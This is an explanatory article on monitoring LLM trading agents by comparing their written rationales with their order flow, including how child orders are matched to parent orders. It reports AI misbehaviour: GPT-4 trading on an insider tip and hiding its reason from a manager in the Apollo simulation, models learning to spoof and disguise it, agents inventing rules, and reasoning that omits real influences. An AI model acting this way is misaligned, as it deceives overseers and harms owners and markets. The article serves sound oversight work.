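# Benign mismatches between a trading agent's rationale and its executed orders

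## From a stated reason to an executed trade

A language-model trading agent uses a large language model to read prices, news and account records, choose what to buy or sell, and submit orders. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys 185 studies of such agents and their methods. It describes a common loop in which the system takes in market information, reasons about it, turns a decision into orders, and feeds the outcome into the next decision. Some agents trade real money, and brokers now let agents place and cancel orders for customers (*TradeGauntlet*, 2026).

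An agent's rationale is the text in which it states what it intends to trade and why, written before or with the decision. Its order flow is the record of every order submission, change, cancellation, rejection and fill (executed trade). A cross-checking monitor compares the two to detect market abuse, and raises an alert when they disagree. Market abuse is either insider dealing or manipulation. Insider dealing is trading on important information that the public does not have. Manipulation includes placing orders intending to cancel them (spoofing) and trading with oneself (wash trading).

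A mismatch is a difference between an agent's rationale and its order flow under a stated matching rule. The two can differ in instrument, side (buy or sell), size, price, timing or purpose. A benign mismatch has some cause other than market abuse or concealment. Benign mismatches are common in ordinary trading. The baseline mismatch rate is the share of non-abusive decisions that show one, and it limits how much real abuse a monitor can catch.

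### The stages of a trade

Suppose an agent holds 1,000 shares of a company and writes that strong earnings justify raising the holding to 6,000. The trade is still only text, but outsiders can already influence it through the agent's inputs. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an altered headline about Nvidia reaches an agent's news feed. The agent stores the belief that the outlook is positive and buys on two later days. Such tampering changes the rationale and the orders together, so comparing them will not reveal it.

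Software then converts the text into an intended position, here a purchase of 5,000 shares. If the agent states a percentage of the portfolio instead of a number of shares, the conversion depends on the account's value and the latest price, and market rules may require rounding. The agent's record of its current holdings can also be wrong. In the Nvidia example, its books show 3,000 shares but the broker's statement shows 2,800, so the agent could state its target correctly and still order the wrong quantity.

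The next step is the risk layer, the software between agent and market that cuts, blocks or closes trades that breach limits. If the firm lets the agent hold at most 5,000 shares of one company, the risk layer reduces, or clips, the purchase to 4,000. The risk layer in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026) can clip a decision, block it or only annotate it. The stricter gate in the cryptocurrency experiment of *FIDES-Live* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) rejects a whole proposal if any part of it fails and never resizes an order. The agent may learn of a reduction at its next turn if the system puts a risk report into the prompt, but the rationale already on file still gives 6,000 as the target.

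The 4,000 shares now form the parent order, the total quantity to be traded under one decision. At this stage, a supervisor may have to approve the order, a broker may refuse it, and a trading desk may offset it against another strategy's sale.

An execution algorithm usually splits a large parent order into smaller child orders, because a single large purchase would push the price up. In the example it sends 20 child orders of 200 shares. The algorithm picks the times and trading venues, and it may cancel and replace child orders as the price moves. None of this appears in the rationale. The cancellations can look like spoofing to a crude monitor. For this reason, the evidence rules in *Your Agent Says Yes* (2026) treat a cancelled order as spoofing only if the trader did not mean to execute it and cancelled it after other participants had responded to it.

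Market conditions determine how much of each order fills and at what price. Suppose 17 child orders execute completely, one executes for only 100 of its 200 shares (a partial fill), and two expire. The agent has bought 3,500 shares, probably at prices somewhat different from the decision price, the market price when it decided.

The resulting position is 4,500 shares, which equals the position before the trade plus the shares bought, minus the shares sold. Tian and colleagues applied the same rule to cash and holdings in 7,299 cryptocurrency account-rounds (one account at one decision time) and 310 share-trading ones, and every one reconciled with its recorded fills. Accounts can reconcile even when the executed trade differs greatly from what the agent intended, because the calculation starts from the fills and ignores the intention. The position can also change later without a new decision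 by the agent, if a protective order triggers, an owner liquidates the account, or an exchange closes a leveraged position that has too little collateral.

The account therefore ends 1,500 shares short of the stated target. A position limit blocked 1,000 of those shares, and the other 500 were not available in the market. A monitor that stores only the rationale and the final position cannot separate these two causes, so it will report one unexplained gap.

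### Why anyone compares the two

Firms have supervised trading algorithms for years without reading any rationales. Ren and colleagues explain that an inspector can read the written logic of a conventional algorithm, whereas a language model supplies a free-text explanation that can misstate why the agent acted. The order audit trail still shows what the agent ordered, but no longer why. Ren and colleagues therefore rank records from exchanges, brokers or blockchains as the strongest evidence and an agent's own reasoning as the weakest. They hold that no stage of the investment process should pass review on the agent's account alone.

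The reason for a trade matters because abusive and legitimate orders often look the same. A purchase shortly before a merger announcement may be lawful or criminal depending on what the buyer knew. Whether an order counts as spoofing likewise depends on the trader's intention. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a simulated market in which a generative order-placement model learned to spoof and to disguise the spoofing as market making, the legitimate business of continuously quoting prices to buy and sell. In a second simulation, a trading program whose only goal was profit discovered spoofing once it could place and cancel orders. An agent given innocent instructions may therefore still place abusive orders, and a written rationale gives a reviewer something to test those orders against.

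### The Apollo simulation and later work

In the best-known demonstration, from 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had OpenAI's GPT-4 play an investment manager under pressure to perform. The model received an insider tip, could trade on it, and then reported to a fictional superior. *When Agents Collude* (2026), which reuses the scenario, describes the tip as news from a colleague named Sally about an unannounced merger involving a company called Linear Group. According to Ren and colleagues, GPT-4 used the tip in the majority of runs and generally concealed its reason for buying when it reported to the manager. The firmest instruction against illegal trading brought the rate of insider trading close to zero but did not eliminate it.

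The model reported the trade but withheld its reason, so a monitor that compared only instrument, side and size would have found nothing wrong. The experimenters could recognise the abuse because they had planted the tip themselves. That also explains why *When Agents Collude* could score its runs so cleanly, with no ambiguous case among the 700 that a human annotator audited. A compliance team does not know in advance which purchases are tainted.

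Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, disputes how much the simulation reveals about the model. A system could toss one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. It would trade and deny it a quarter of the time, without selecting the denial for its effect on the reader. Shkolnikov adds that the experiment supplied the role, the pressure and the opportunity, and that changing the system instructions greatly changed how often the model traded. The objection is sound as far as motive goes, and it is a reason not to infer concealment from one false statement. A false report to a manager is still a problem for a firm, whatever produced it.

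Shkolnikov also cautions against treating a later explanation as evidence of an earlier reason. When someone asks a model why it traded, the question becomes part of the input, and the model may come up with a reason that played no part in the decision. A monitor should therefore compare orders with text written before or during the decision, and keep reports written after the trade separate.

*ReguSim* (2026), a later simulation of financial compliance, distinguishes the agent's stated reasoning, the action it attempts, the enforcement at execution and the evidence available to a monitor. A trader in the simulation may correctly mention a restriction on reselling shares and still sell the restricted shares.

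Researchers have also looked for disagreement in ordinary trading, with no planted tip. *AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models simulated accounts in Chinese shares for 82 trading days and compared each model's reports, its requests, the system's responses and the changes in the account. Qwen3 235B's descriptions of its trades disagreed with the account at 25.0% of the points where it traded. The simulator fills every accepted order immediately and in full, so slicing, partial fills and price moves can't be the cause. It does reject orders that break its rules, so some of the disagreement could still come from outside the model. DeepSeek V3.1 showed no execution discrepancies under the same conditions, which suggests that errors of this type depend heavily on the model.

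Tian and colleagues found a case in which a DeepSeek model's report had the correct cash, holdings and account value, and its summary was right that no orders had been sent, but the field for completed orders contained the number two. Their automatic checks cover structured fields like this one but not the prose of the rationale. When Ren and colleagues coded the literature, they found only a handful of studies that linked an order to the intent behind it.

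### TradeArena, DX Terminal Pro and DXAP

Three systems supply much of the available evidence on what happens between an agent's decision and its fills.

Xue used TradeArena, a simulated testbed that logs each observation, the agent's intended portfolio, the changes the risk layer made, the orders and the fills. Its execution simulator includes fees, delays, liquidity limits, rejections and partial fills. The experiments cover three artificial assets, weekly decisions on the S&P 500, bitcoin and ether, and hourly decisions on 51 American shares. The log is especially useful for studying mismatches because it records intended and approved positions side by side. The fills come from a model of the market, so their frequencies depend on the model's settings.

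*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes DX Terminal Pro, a system of trading agents that ran with real money for 21 days in February and March 2026. Each of its 3,505 users funded an agent with the cryptocurrency ether. The agents traded 12 speculative tokens, and all ran on the same language model. The system called the model 7.5 million times, and each call had to end in a choice to buy, sell or observe. About 300,000 blockchain actions followed. Users could not choose individual trades, but they could set preferences through sliders and written strategies, pause an agent or liquidate its holdings. The system enforced limits on trade size and acceptable price slippage outside the model. For each call, the log links the user's instructions, the prompt, the reasoning, the chosen action, the result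 of the checks and the outcome on the blockchain.

The same laboratory then built DXAP, whose agents trade perpetual futures, leveraged contracts with no expiry date. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) covers 231,638 completed turns and 14,596 fills from June to August 2026. Most accounts held \$10,000 of simulated money and traded at live prices. Their orders filled at the current market price with no slippage, so DXAP will understate mismatches that arise during execution. It is more informative about what agents write and how the surrounding software handles their instructions. In both cases, the laboratory measured a system it had built.

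### Three kinds of mismatch

Some mismatches are caused by the systems around the agent, as with the limit and the unfilled orders in the earlier example. Software faults can also cause them. In one 48-hour window on DXAP, an error in a quota left 24 of 35 newly opened positions without the protective order they should have had. An agent that had promised to cap its losses would appear to have broken that promise. The cause in such a case is recorded in a log that the agent does not write, and a monitor with access to that log can identify it.

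Other mismatches are honest errors by the agent, such as a wrong quantity, a misread balance, or an incorrectly described trade. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) used poker to estimate how often agents depart from their own stated decisions. When the models put the decision in an explicit tag, their play contradicted it in 0.7% to 1.8% of cases. When a simple program tried to extract the decision from free text, the apparent rate for two of the models was 22% and 26%. Most of that difference came from the program misreading the text, so a monitor can also report mismatches that don't exist.

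Some agent errors produce no mismatch between rationale and orders. In tests before the launch of DX Terminal Pro, 57% of sell decisions cited rules that the agents had invented; the share fell to 3% after changes to the prompt. On DXAP, one agent opened 31 of 32 positions under strategy text that its owner had deleted. In both cases, the orders could match the rationale but depart from the owner's instructions. To find such errors, a monitor needs those instructions as well as the rationale and the orders.

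The remaining kind is concealment, in which the agent uses the text to hide the purpose of the trade, as in the Apollo simulation. Machinery changes and honest errors are benign in the sense used here because neither involves abuse or an attempt to hide it. They can still be expensive, and a firm may need to fix them urgently.

Honest error and concealment are hard to tell apart because both can leave the same false sentence next to the same order. Shkolnikov proposes comparing errors by who gains from them. Denying a real insider trade protects the profit, whereas confessing to one that never happened gains nothing. If a model makes the first false statement much more often than the second, that is some evidence that the benefit of misleading the reader plays a part. A lopsided pattern is not enough by itself to show concealment. In Wang's poker test, Claude Haiku 4.5 misapplied its own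 stated rule 218 times, and 99.5% of those mistakes were on the cautious side, even though there was nobody to deceive. The comparison also needs many decisions, so it is better evidence about an agent's habits than about the single trade that raised an alert.

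## Turning the rationale into claims that orders can be checked against

To compare a written rationale with an order, a monitor first needs a record of what the agent committed to, in fields that correspond to those of the order. If the monitor gets that record wrong or attaches it to the wrong order, it will report a mismatch that neither the agent nor the market caused.

### From a sentence to a record

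Most of what an order can confirm or contradict in a rationale fits into seven fields: the instrument, the side, the size or target weight, any price condition, the horizon, the purpose and the exit plan. Suppose the agent in the earlier example, which holds 1,000 shares of a fictional company called Alder Foods, writes: "Alder Foods beat earnings expectations, so I am raising the holding to 6,000 shares, paying no more than \$50. I will sell if the company cuts its guidance."

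| Field | Value in the record | Basis in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Alder Foods ordinary shares | "Alder Foods", matched to a ticker |
| Side | Buy | Inferred, because the target exceeds the current holding |
| Size | Target holding of 6,000 shares | "to 6,000 shares" |
| Price condition | At most \$50 | "no more than \$50" |
| Horizon | Not stated | None |
| Purpose | Larger position after strong earnings | "beat earnings expectations" |
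| Exit plan | Sell if guidance falls; no price or date stated | The second sentence |

The text gives the target of 6,000 shares but not the quantity to buy, 5,000. Software has to derive that quantity from the target and the holding, and should store it as a derived value next to the holding it used. If an extractor reads "to 6,000" as "by 6,000", the check will wrongly report that the order is 1,000 shares short. An extractor can also mistake a ceiling in an agent's rationale for a target. Some agents on DX Terminal Pro made this mistake with the phrase "allocate up to 33%" in their prompt and kept rebalancing towards 33%.

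A target weight has to be converted into a number of shares before an order can be checked against it. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 language models live. Each agent gave only the percentage of its portfolio to hold in each asset, and software worked out the trades. The target number of shares is the weight multiplied by the account's value and divided by the share price. In an account worth \$1,000,000, a weight of 30% at \$50 a share comes to 6,000 shares, so an agent that holds 1,000 must buy 5,000. If the price rises to \$51 before the conversion, the account is worth \$1,001,000, the same weight comes to 5,888 shares, and the order shrinks to 4,888. *LiveTradeBench* revalues the portfolio in this way, using the next observed price before converting. The record should therefore keep the weight as the agent gave it, together with the price and account value that the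 software used.

Even the instrument can be ambiguous, since a rationale that mentions Alphabet does not specify which of its two listed share classes to buy. In a test on 100 financial articles, the investment publication Hedge Fund Alpha asked models to return each ticker with the company's name, the words supporting the match and a confidence score, then standardised the tickers in a separate step. The supporting words are worth keeping for every field because they let a reviewer see within seconds whether the agent or the extractor caused an alert.

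"Not stated" has to be an allowed value. If the extractor fills an empty horizon with a default of one day, an order that takes three days to complete will seem to contradict a horizon the agent never stated. "Unable to determine" is also useful for text that is missing or unreadable. Liu and colleagues separated these cases when they checked what models wrote about their own accounts. DeepSeek V3.1 made a checkable statement in only 12 of 51 trades and got none wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 made one in 178 of 183 trades, and 71 were definitely wrong. Haiku's record is worse, but DeepSeek's is based on only 12 trades with checkable statements. An agent that writes less gives a monitor fewer chances to find an error, so an error rate means little without the share of trades that had a checkable claim.

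Language models can do much of this reading. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-6 Pro and GPT-6 Astra a few worked examples and had them judge the evidence, account statements and continuity behind more than 1,200 trades. The models agreed with the experts' final labels 93.8% and 91.6% of the time on average, while the two human annotators agreed with each other 95.8% of the time. Both models did worst at judging whether the cited material supported the rationale. Extracting a side or a size is easier, but a firm should still label a sample by hand to measure its own extractor's error rate.

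### Linking the record to its orders

Barton and colleagues link DXAP's historical records by turn, by attempt, and by the versions of the prompt template and user configuration that applied at that turn. The turn identifier picks out one decision, and the attempt identifier separates a retry from the try before it, whose rationale may differ. The configuration version identifies the owner's settings and strategy text at that turn. Software should attach the turn and attempt identifiers to each order when submitting it, because matching afterwards by instrument and time will pair the wrong records once an agent trades the same instrument twice in quick succession.

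The record should include the prompt version because small edits to the prompt can change the reasons agents give. In one test version of DX Terminal Pro, a sentence about the 2.3% trading fee was in the eighth paragraph of the prompt, and 3% of the reasoning samples mentioned the fee. When the developers moved the sentence to the first paragraph, 74% did. Monitoring that tracked stated reasons but not the prompt version would have shown a sudden change in the agents with no visible cause.

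The monitor needs to link each order to the owner's settings in force when it was placed. If an owner deletes a strategy at noon, checking the morning's orders against the new settings will make them look unauthorised. If the agent keeps following the deleted strategy, checking the afternoon's orders against the morning's settings will make them look proper. The monitor also needs to account for which instruction prevails when two conflict. On DX Terminal Pro the sliders limited what strategy text could do, whereas on DXAP the text routinely overrode the slider for trading frequency.

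A faulty link between rationale and orders can create a mismatch by itself. Analysis code for DXAP once read only the last message of turns that contained five. Suppose an agent states its target in the second message, places a buy order in the third, and says in the fifth that it will keep watching the market. Code that keeps only the fifth message will pair the purchase with an apparent decision to wait. The laboratory now has a rule to read the whole turn, one of 17 rules it adopted after retractions or failed claims. The linked record should also include tool results, because a call can reach its destination and still fail.

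DX Terminal Pro's log shows what a complete chain makes possible. The owner's settings and strategies were stored on the blockchain, and the system read the latest version before every call. Each call also carried a hash, a short code computed from data, that tied the action to the prompt behind it. Suppose an owner expected a purchase that never happened. Barton and colleagues list several explanations that would look identical in a summary of results:

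- The model misunderstood its instructions, which shows up when a reviewer compares the prompt with the reasoning.
- The owner's strategy contradicted itself or the sliders, for instance by demanding a permanent holding while the holding-style slider was set to short.
- The risk setting made the requested trade impossible.
- The agent relied on an outdated memory.
- The agent did request the trade, and the checks rejected it correctly.

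Only the first and fourth are errors by the agent. A monitor that stored just the rationale and the orders would put all five in one category.

Ren and colleagues checked the literature for five elements: time-stamped inputs, the reasoning, the link from order to intent, the model's version and configuration, and any human intervention. The most any study recorded was three. In their example record for the Nvidia trade, the rationale with its stated confidence is the only field that relies on the agent's own report. The others come from the firm's logs, the broker's confirmation or a rerun of the decision.

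### Invented rules and outdated instructions

A rationale may be wrong even when it is attached to the right order. Before launch, DX Terminal Pro's agents invented rules with names such as "Rule A" and "Hierarchy rule #2". The prompt contributed to this because it contained law-like wording and showed agents their past decisions, which they treated as precedents. The developers removed that wording, described past decisions as context, and prohibited invented thresholds and named rules. They also listed motives agents had made up, such as "mandatory redeployment" of idle money. With these changes, the share of sell decisions citing such rules fell from 57% to 3%.

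Barton and colleagues report that fabrication continued in production, affecting 13.3% of trades at first and 6.1% after three weeks. The prompt did not change during those weeks, so prompt edits do not explain the decline. These figures cover all trades, while the pre-launch figures cover only sales, so the two pairs should not be read as a single trend. Among decisions to observe rather than trade, the share with fabricated reasons stayed between 41% and 54%. Even at the lower production rate, a monitor that flagged every fabricated reason would raise about 61 alerts per thousand trades before checking any quantities or prices.

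A monitor can catch many of these cases without judging the prose. DX Terminal Pro gave each active strategy a label, and an agent was supposed to include the label in its request only when the trade directly carried out that strategy. A program can check the label against the list of strategies active at the time. It can also search the stored prompt for any rule cited in the rationale.

Outdated text is harder to spot because the instruction was once real. The DXAP agent that traded under a deleted strategy was still citing it three weeks later. Barton and colleagues treat agents' memory as a channel for such contamination. Two thirds of the 77,269 memory operations were compactions, which are meant to shorten the memory file, but 40% of these made it longer. Agents that wrote to memory more often tended to earn less, although the correlation is weak and does not show causation. Some DXAP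 agents also reported receiving funding, the periodic payment between buyers and sellers of perpetual futures, on a simulated venue that paid none.

Other errors concern the evidence behind a trade. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) found inconsistent retrieved data, misread financial figures and faulty arithmetic across several models and prompting methods. In the simulated Chinese accounts, one model described forecast profits as earnings already made, and another took trading volume as proof that money was flowing into a share. Liu and colleagues checked 1,384 trades and marked 399 because the rationale invented, distorted or contradicted its sources, or could not be verified. They marked 613, including some of the same trades, for not adequately addressing an important fact.

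A rationale can also justify each position well but overlook the risk of holding them together. Xue describes a model that proposed large positions in pairs of shares whose prices moved closely together, and justified each position with reasons about that company alone. Every order would match its stated reason, but the combined positions would amount to nearly one large bet.

Many of these errors leave the order matching its stated plan, so for each decision the monitor should record separately whether the order follows from the stated intention and whether the stated reason is true. If it merges the two results, the many factual errors will hide the much smaller number of orders that depart from the plan.

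### Whether the written reason influenced the trade

A stated reason can be accurate and still have had no influence on the decision. The DX laboratory tested this by rebuilding trading scenarios from the live market and rotating 383 ticker names through them over 18,560 model calls, so that the names varied independently of the market figures. Models chose tokens named after animals more often than others, even when their explanations cited market data. A reviewer of one of those trades would find real figures and a matching order. The preference shows up only when an experimenter changes the name and holds the figures constant.

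Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it reflects the factors that produced the answer. A common test is to plant a hint in the prompt, such as an answer attributed to an authority. If the hint changes the model's answer but the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning is unfaithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) credits this approach to Turpin and colleagues, who found that such hints systematically influenced models' answers without appearing in their explanations.

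Results since then vary widely. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models disclosed their use of hints in only 1% to 20% of cases. A 2026 study by Young found faithfulness between 39.7% and 89.9% across 12 models with downloadable weights, and that training method predicted faithfulness better than model size did. Scoring may explain part of the variation, since *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports that results depend on which classifier grades the reasoning. These figures are good evidence that omissions are common, but they can't be used to reliably estimate the rate in any particular trading system.

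Training can make the problem worse. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers cut faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points without reducing accuracy. Some trading models similarly learn from realised returns, and Ren and colleagues conclude that these models' reasoning does not record how they decided. In other experiments, models had settled on an answer before writing their reasoning, or the last 15% to 30% of a chain of reasoning had no effect on the result.

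Ren and colleagues report that, on financial classification tasks, models' explanations of which inputs mattered did not match the inputs that drove their answers. DXAP's developers required agents to calculate how far the price could move before the exchange would close the position. The agents stated this distance in 45.0% of the turns in which they opened a position, but the requirement did not change the sizes they chose. Positions with a stated distance were liquidated 5.8% of the time, against 1.2% for the rest. The developers attribute this to agents stating the figure when they already intended an aggressive trade. A monitor that treated the calculation as a sign of caution would have rated the riskier positions as safer.

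Most hint tests use questions with fixed answers, and they measure whether a model discloses an influence, not whether it carries out its stated decision, so none of these percentages is a mismatch rate. In Wang's poker test, models departed from an explicitly marked decision less than 2% of the time. An agent can reliably buy what it said it would buy while giving unreliable reasons for the purchase. A monitor can therefore strictly enforce the stated instrument, side and size, but should treat the stated purpose as a lead for a reviewer.

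The purpose field is still worth collecting. Sydney Von Arx and Amy Deng of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argued in 2025 that reasoning can be highly informative even when it is unfaithful. If an agent writes down an insider tip, the monitor can use that information even if the rest of the account is incomplete. A rationale that mentions no tip is much weaker evidence that the agent didn't use one. *Lie to Me* cites work showing that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it leaves out key factors.

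### Free text, structured fields and the time of writing

Much of the extraction problem disappears if the agent fills in the fields itself. In Alpha Arena, a contest in which six models traded cryptocurrency futures with real money, each response included the trade, its size and leverage, a justification, a confidence score and an exit plan. On DX Terminal Pro, each structured request included a one- or two-line note naming the strategy or slider and the main market signal. With fixed fields, a monitor also avoids the misreadings that inflated the free-text figures in the poker test.

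In *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading*, Huang, Alrassan and colleagues (2026) extended the structure to the agents' reasons. Their agents wrote numbered claims, each with the codes of the data it relied on, its assumptions, a confidence level and the evidence that would refute it. Every position had to cite the claims that supported it. A program can therefore trace a share's recent return through a claim to a portfolio weight, and can detect a position that no claim supports.

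Structuring a rationale does not make its reasons true or useful. In Huang and colleagues' study, the most detailed prompts raised another model's rating of the reasoning from about 0.72 to 0.84 on a scale of zero to one, but the ratings had almost no correlation with returns across 210 runs. Agents given the most detailed prompts also held 17.0% of their portfolios in cash, compared with 8.1% for the basic version. The study changed the instructions and the format together, so the format may not have caused these differences. A firm that adds such fields to a live agent should still retest how the agent trades.

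Requiring a field may lead a model to invent an answer, such as an exit price. Allowing "not stated" reduces the pressure to do so. For exit plans, a better remedy is to have the system act on what the field contains. About 83% of new positions on DXAP came with a stated stop-loss and profit target. When the system turned those levels into standing orders, the laboratory found no abandoned plan among 131 exits. Some free text should remain alongside the fields, since an agent may disclose a purpose the designers didn't anticipate.

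The timing of the text matters as much as its format. The AStockArena reports come at the end of each decision window, after any trade, and for some models they are less accurate than the trade requests. DeepSeek V3.2's descriptions failed the check against the account at 10.0% of its trading points, but its trade requests failed at only 1.7%. For GLM 4.7 the figures were 13.3% and zero, and the same 13.3% of points lacked a valid report, so missing reports probably account for the whole difference. A monitor that used these reports as rationales would attribute reporting errors to the orders. Newer models may do better, since GPT-6 Sol had no such failures at 96 trading points.

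To guard against reasons invented afterwards, Xia and colleagues recommend that each account written after a trade cite the order's identifier and a hash of the market data at the time of the order. An auditor can then check, for example, whether the gap between buying and selling prices was as wide as the agent claimed. Such checks can verify the circumstances of the trade, but not that they were the agent's reason for making it.

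A rationale written before the order avoids hindsight, but the agent may revise its plan after checking a price, so the monitor should use the last intention recorded before submission and keep earlier drafts for reference. Ren and colleagues describe a stricter design in which the agent can only propose a trade in fixed fields. Separate software checks the proposal and issues a single-use token valid for that exact trade. This design guarantees that the stated intention matches the order at submission, so any difference must arise afterward.

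Automatic retries need care under any of these designs. Huang and colleagues had a second model check whether an agent's decision followed from its reasoning, and sent failures back for another try. This can catch errors before they reach the market. But if the system overwrites the first attempt, nobody can learn from it, and repeated retries may produce a rationale that fits the trade better than it reflects the decision.

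If a firm does not save the rationale, it cannot count on recovering it by running the agent again, because the new rationale will often be for a different trade. When Barton and colleagues repeated the same captured scenarios three times and required a trade, one model changed its choice of instrument or side in 35% of them, and two others did so in roughly 90% to 95%.

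## Matching many small orders to one decision

A large parent order may reach the market as hundreds of child orders. If a monitor compares each child order with the rationale, nearly every one will have a different size from the order the rationale describes. The monitor first has to combine the child orders into the original parent order.

### Why and how algorithms slice

A large order moves the price against the trader because it uses up the shares offered at the best price and shows others that somebody wants to trade a large amount. In *The Anatomy of Trading Algorithms*, Beason and Wahal (2020) studied four algorithms that institutions use to trade US shares. They estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in the size of a parent order raises its expected trading cost by 31% to 38%, depending on the algorithm.

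Slicing hides an order's size, but not indefinitely. *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders* (Van Kervel and Menkveld, 2017) reports that high-frequency traders in Swedish shares at first took the other side of large orders, but tended to start trading in the same direction as the institution when an order lasted more than about seven hours. Regular timing can also make an order easier to spot. *Order anticipation around predictable trades* (Sağlam, 2020) reports that the price of Coca-Cola shares fell and rose in alternating half-hours on 19 July 2012, possibly because an algorithm was trading by the clock. IBM, McDonald's and Apple shares showed the same pattern that day. Many algorithms randomise their timing to make orders harder to spot, so a monitor should not expect slices at exact intervals.

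Shen (2020), in *A Stochastic LQR Model for Child Order Placement in Algorithmic Trading*, divides a typical algorithm into two layers. The upper layer sets a schedule, for example by dividing 100,000 shares among 36 five-minute periods. The lower layer decides how to trade each period's quantity: which venues to use, when to wait for a better price, and when to pay the price on offer. Three schedules are especially common:

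- A time-weighted schedule (TWAP) spreads the order evenly over time. For 50,000 shares over an hour in five-minute slices, each slice is about 4,167 shares.
- A volume-weighted schedule (VWAP) follows the market's usual daily pattern. If 12% of the hour's trading normally takes place in the first five minutes, the first slice is 6,000 shares.
- A percentage-of-volume schedule (POV) follows trading as it happens. At 10%, the algorithm buys 10,000 shares for every 100,000 that the market trades. If the market trades only 300,000 shares in the hour, the algorithm will have bought 30,000 by the end.

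The monitor should read the schedule from the parent order's settings. A burst of buying would be odd under a time-weighted schedule but normal under a percentage-of-volume schedule on a busy morning.

### One purchase seen two ways

Suppose an agent at a large fund writes that it will buy 50,000 shares of Alder Foods this morning, paying no more than \$50.50. The algorithm uses a time-weighted schedule from 10:00 to 11:00, with eight slices of 4,200 shares and four of 4,100. It starts each slice with passive orders, which wait at the best price that buyers are currently offering (the best bid). If that price moves, the algorithm cancels its order and posts a new one. Near the end of the slice it buys whatever is left with an aggressive order, which accepts the sellers' price. The first slice might look like this:

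| Time | Event | Shares | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:05 | New order at the best bid | 2,000 | \$50.00 |
| 10:00:31 | Fill | 600 | \$50.00 |
| 10:01:10 | Cancellation, because the best bid has risen | 1,400 | \$50.00 |
| 10:01:10 | New order | 1,400 | \$50.01 |
| 10:02:02 | Fill | 1,400 | \$50.01 |
| 10:02:03 | New order | 2,200 | \$50.01 |
| 10:03:40 | Cancellation, because the best bid has risen | 2,200 | \$50.01 |
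| 10:03:40 | New order | 2,200 | \$50.02 |
| 10:04:20 | Fill | 700 | \$50.02 |
| 10:04:50 | Cancellation, because the slice is ending | 1,500 | \$50.02 |
| 10:04:50 | New order at the sellers' price | 1,500 | \$50.04 |
| 10:04:50 | Fill | 1,500 | \$50.04 |

In five minutes the algorithm has submitted orders for 9,300 shares, cancelled 5,100 and bought 4,200. If the other eleven slices go the same way, the hour will produce 60 orders, 36 cancellations and 48 fills. To a monitor that reads these one at a time, all 60 orders will appear to be the wrong size, because the largest is less than 5% of the stated quantity, and the 36 cancellations will look like changes of mind.

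The same hour can be summarized as one parent order in which the agent bought 50,000 shares of Alder Foods between 10:00 and 11:00, sold none, and paid less than \$50.50 per share throughout. Every field matches the rationale.

### What institutional algorithms send

Beason and Wahal had access to both levels of this record for real orders. Their data came from one of the ten largest US brokers by volume and covered every parent order that clients sent to four of its standard algorithms from 2012 to 2016. The clients were 961 institutions, including conventional fund managers and hedge funds.

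| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Parent orders | 2,348,390 |
| Child orders | More than 300 million |
| Value of a parent order | Mean \$287,000, median \$17,000 |
| Duration of a parent order | Mean 84 minutes, median 19 minutes |
| Average child orders per parent | 126 |
| Average fills per parent | 38 |
| Total value of parent orders | \$675 billion |
| Total value of child orders | \$2.1 trillion |
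| Total value traded | \$388 billion |

The institutions traded about 57% of what they asked for, so unfilled remainders alone often cause a mismatch. The child orders add up to about three times the value of the parent orders, because an algorithm that cancels and reposts an order submits the same demand again. A monitor that adds up submitted orders will therefore report that agents habitually overtrade.

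On average across parent orders, ordinary limit orders made up 81.5% of the value of child orders. Pegged orders, which are hidden orders whose price moves automatically with the best quotes, made up 18.1%, and market orders, which accept any price, made up only 0.4%. By number, 65% of the limit orders were passive and 24% were aggressive. Aggressive orders had a larger share by value, about 43% of all child orders, partly because algorithms keep passive orders small to limit their losses if the price moves against them.

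The algorithms also switched back and forth between the two styles. Parent orders with at least 50 child orders went through an average of 63 runs of consecutive orders in the same style. About 46% of the runs were passive, 38% aggressive and 16% priced in between. The chance of a switch depended on whether the previous run had produced a fill, but recent price moves had almost no effect. A sudden turn to aggressive buying is therefore poor evidence that the agent has become more eager to buy or learned something new.

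These figures are a decade old and come from a single broker's standard products, so a firm should calculate its own ratios before setting thresholds. Detailed records of this kind are scarce because institutions and brokers prefer to keep them private. *Broker colocation and the execution costs of customer and proprietary orders* (Sagade, Scharnowski and Westheide, June 2026) still cites Beason and Wahal for the share of child orders that go to public exchanges, and its own data are from May 2013.

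### Putting the parent order back together

A firm that controls its own systems can avoid guesswork by giving each parent order an identifier and keeping it on everything that follows. The matching then takes four steps:

1. When software creates the parent order, it attaches the turn and attempt identifiers of the agent's decision. Every later system copies the parent's identifier onto each child order.
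2. The monitor links each replacement to the order it replaced. In the example, this shows that the 1,400 shares at \$50.01 are the same demand as the 1,400 cancelled at \$50.00.
3. It adds up the fills and compares the total, the times and the worst price with the rationale. Cancelled orders stay attached to the parent but do not count towards the total.
4. It lists child orders that have no parent, and parent orders that have no children.

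The last step is easy to omit but may be the most valuable. No recorded decision explains a child order with no parent, so it is more worrying than a purchase that was 2% too small.

One parent order can also serve several decisions. Beason and Wahal explain that an institution's order system may combine different managers' orders for the same stock into one block, then divide the fills among the managers by preset rules. If two agents decide to buy 30,000 and 20,000 shares, the broker may see a single order for 50,000. The monitor then needs the allocation record to tell how much each agent received.

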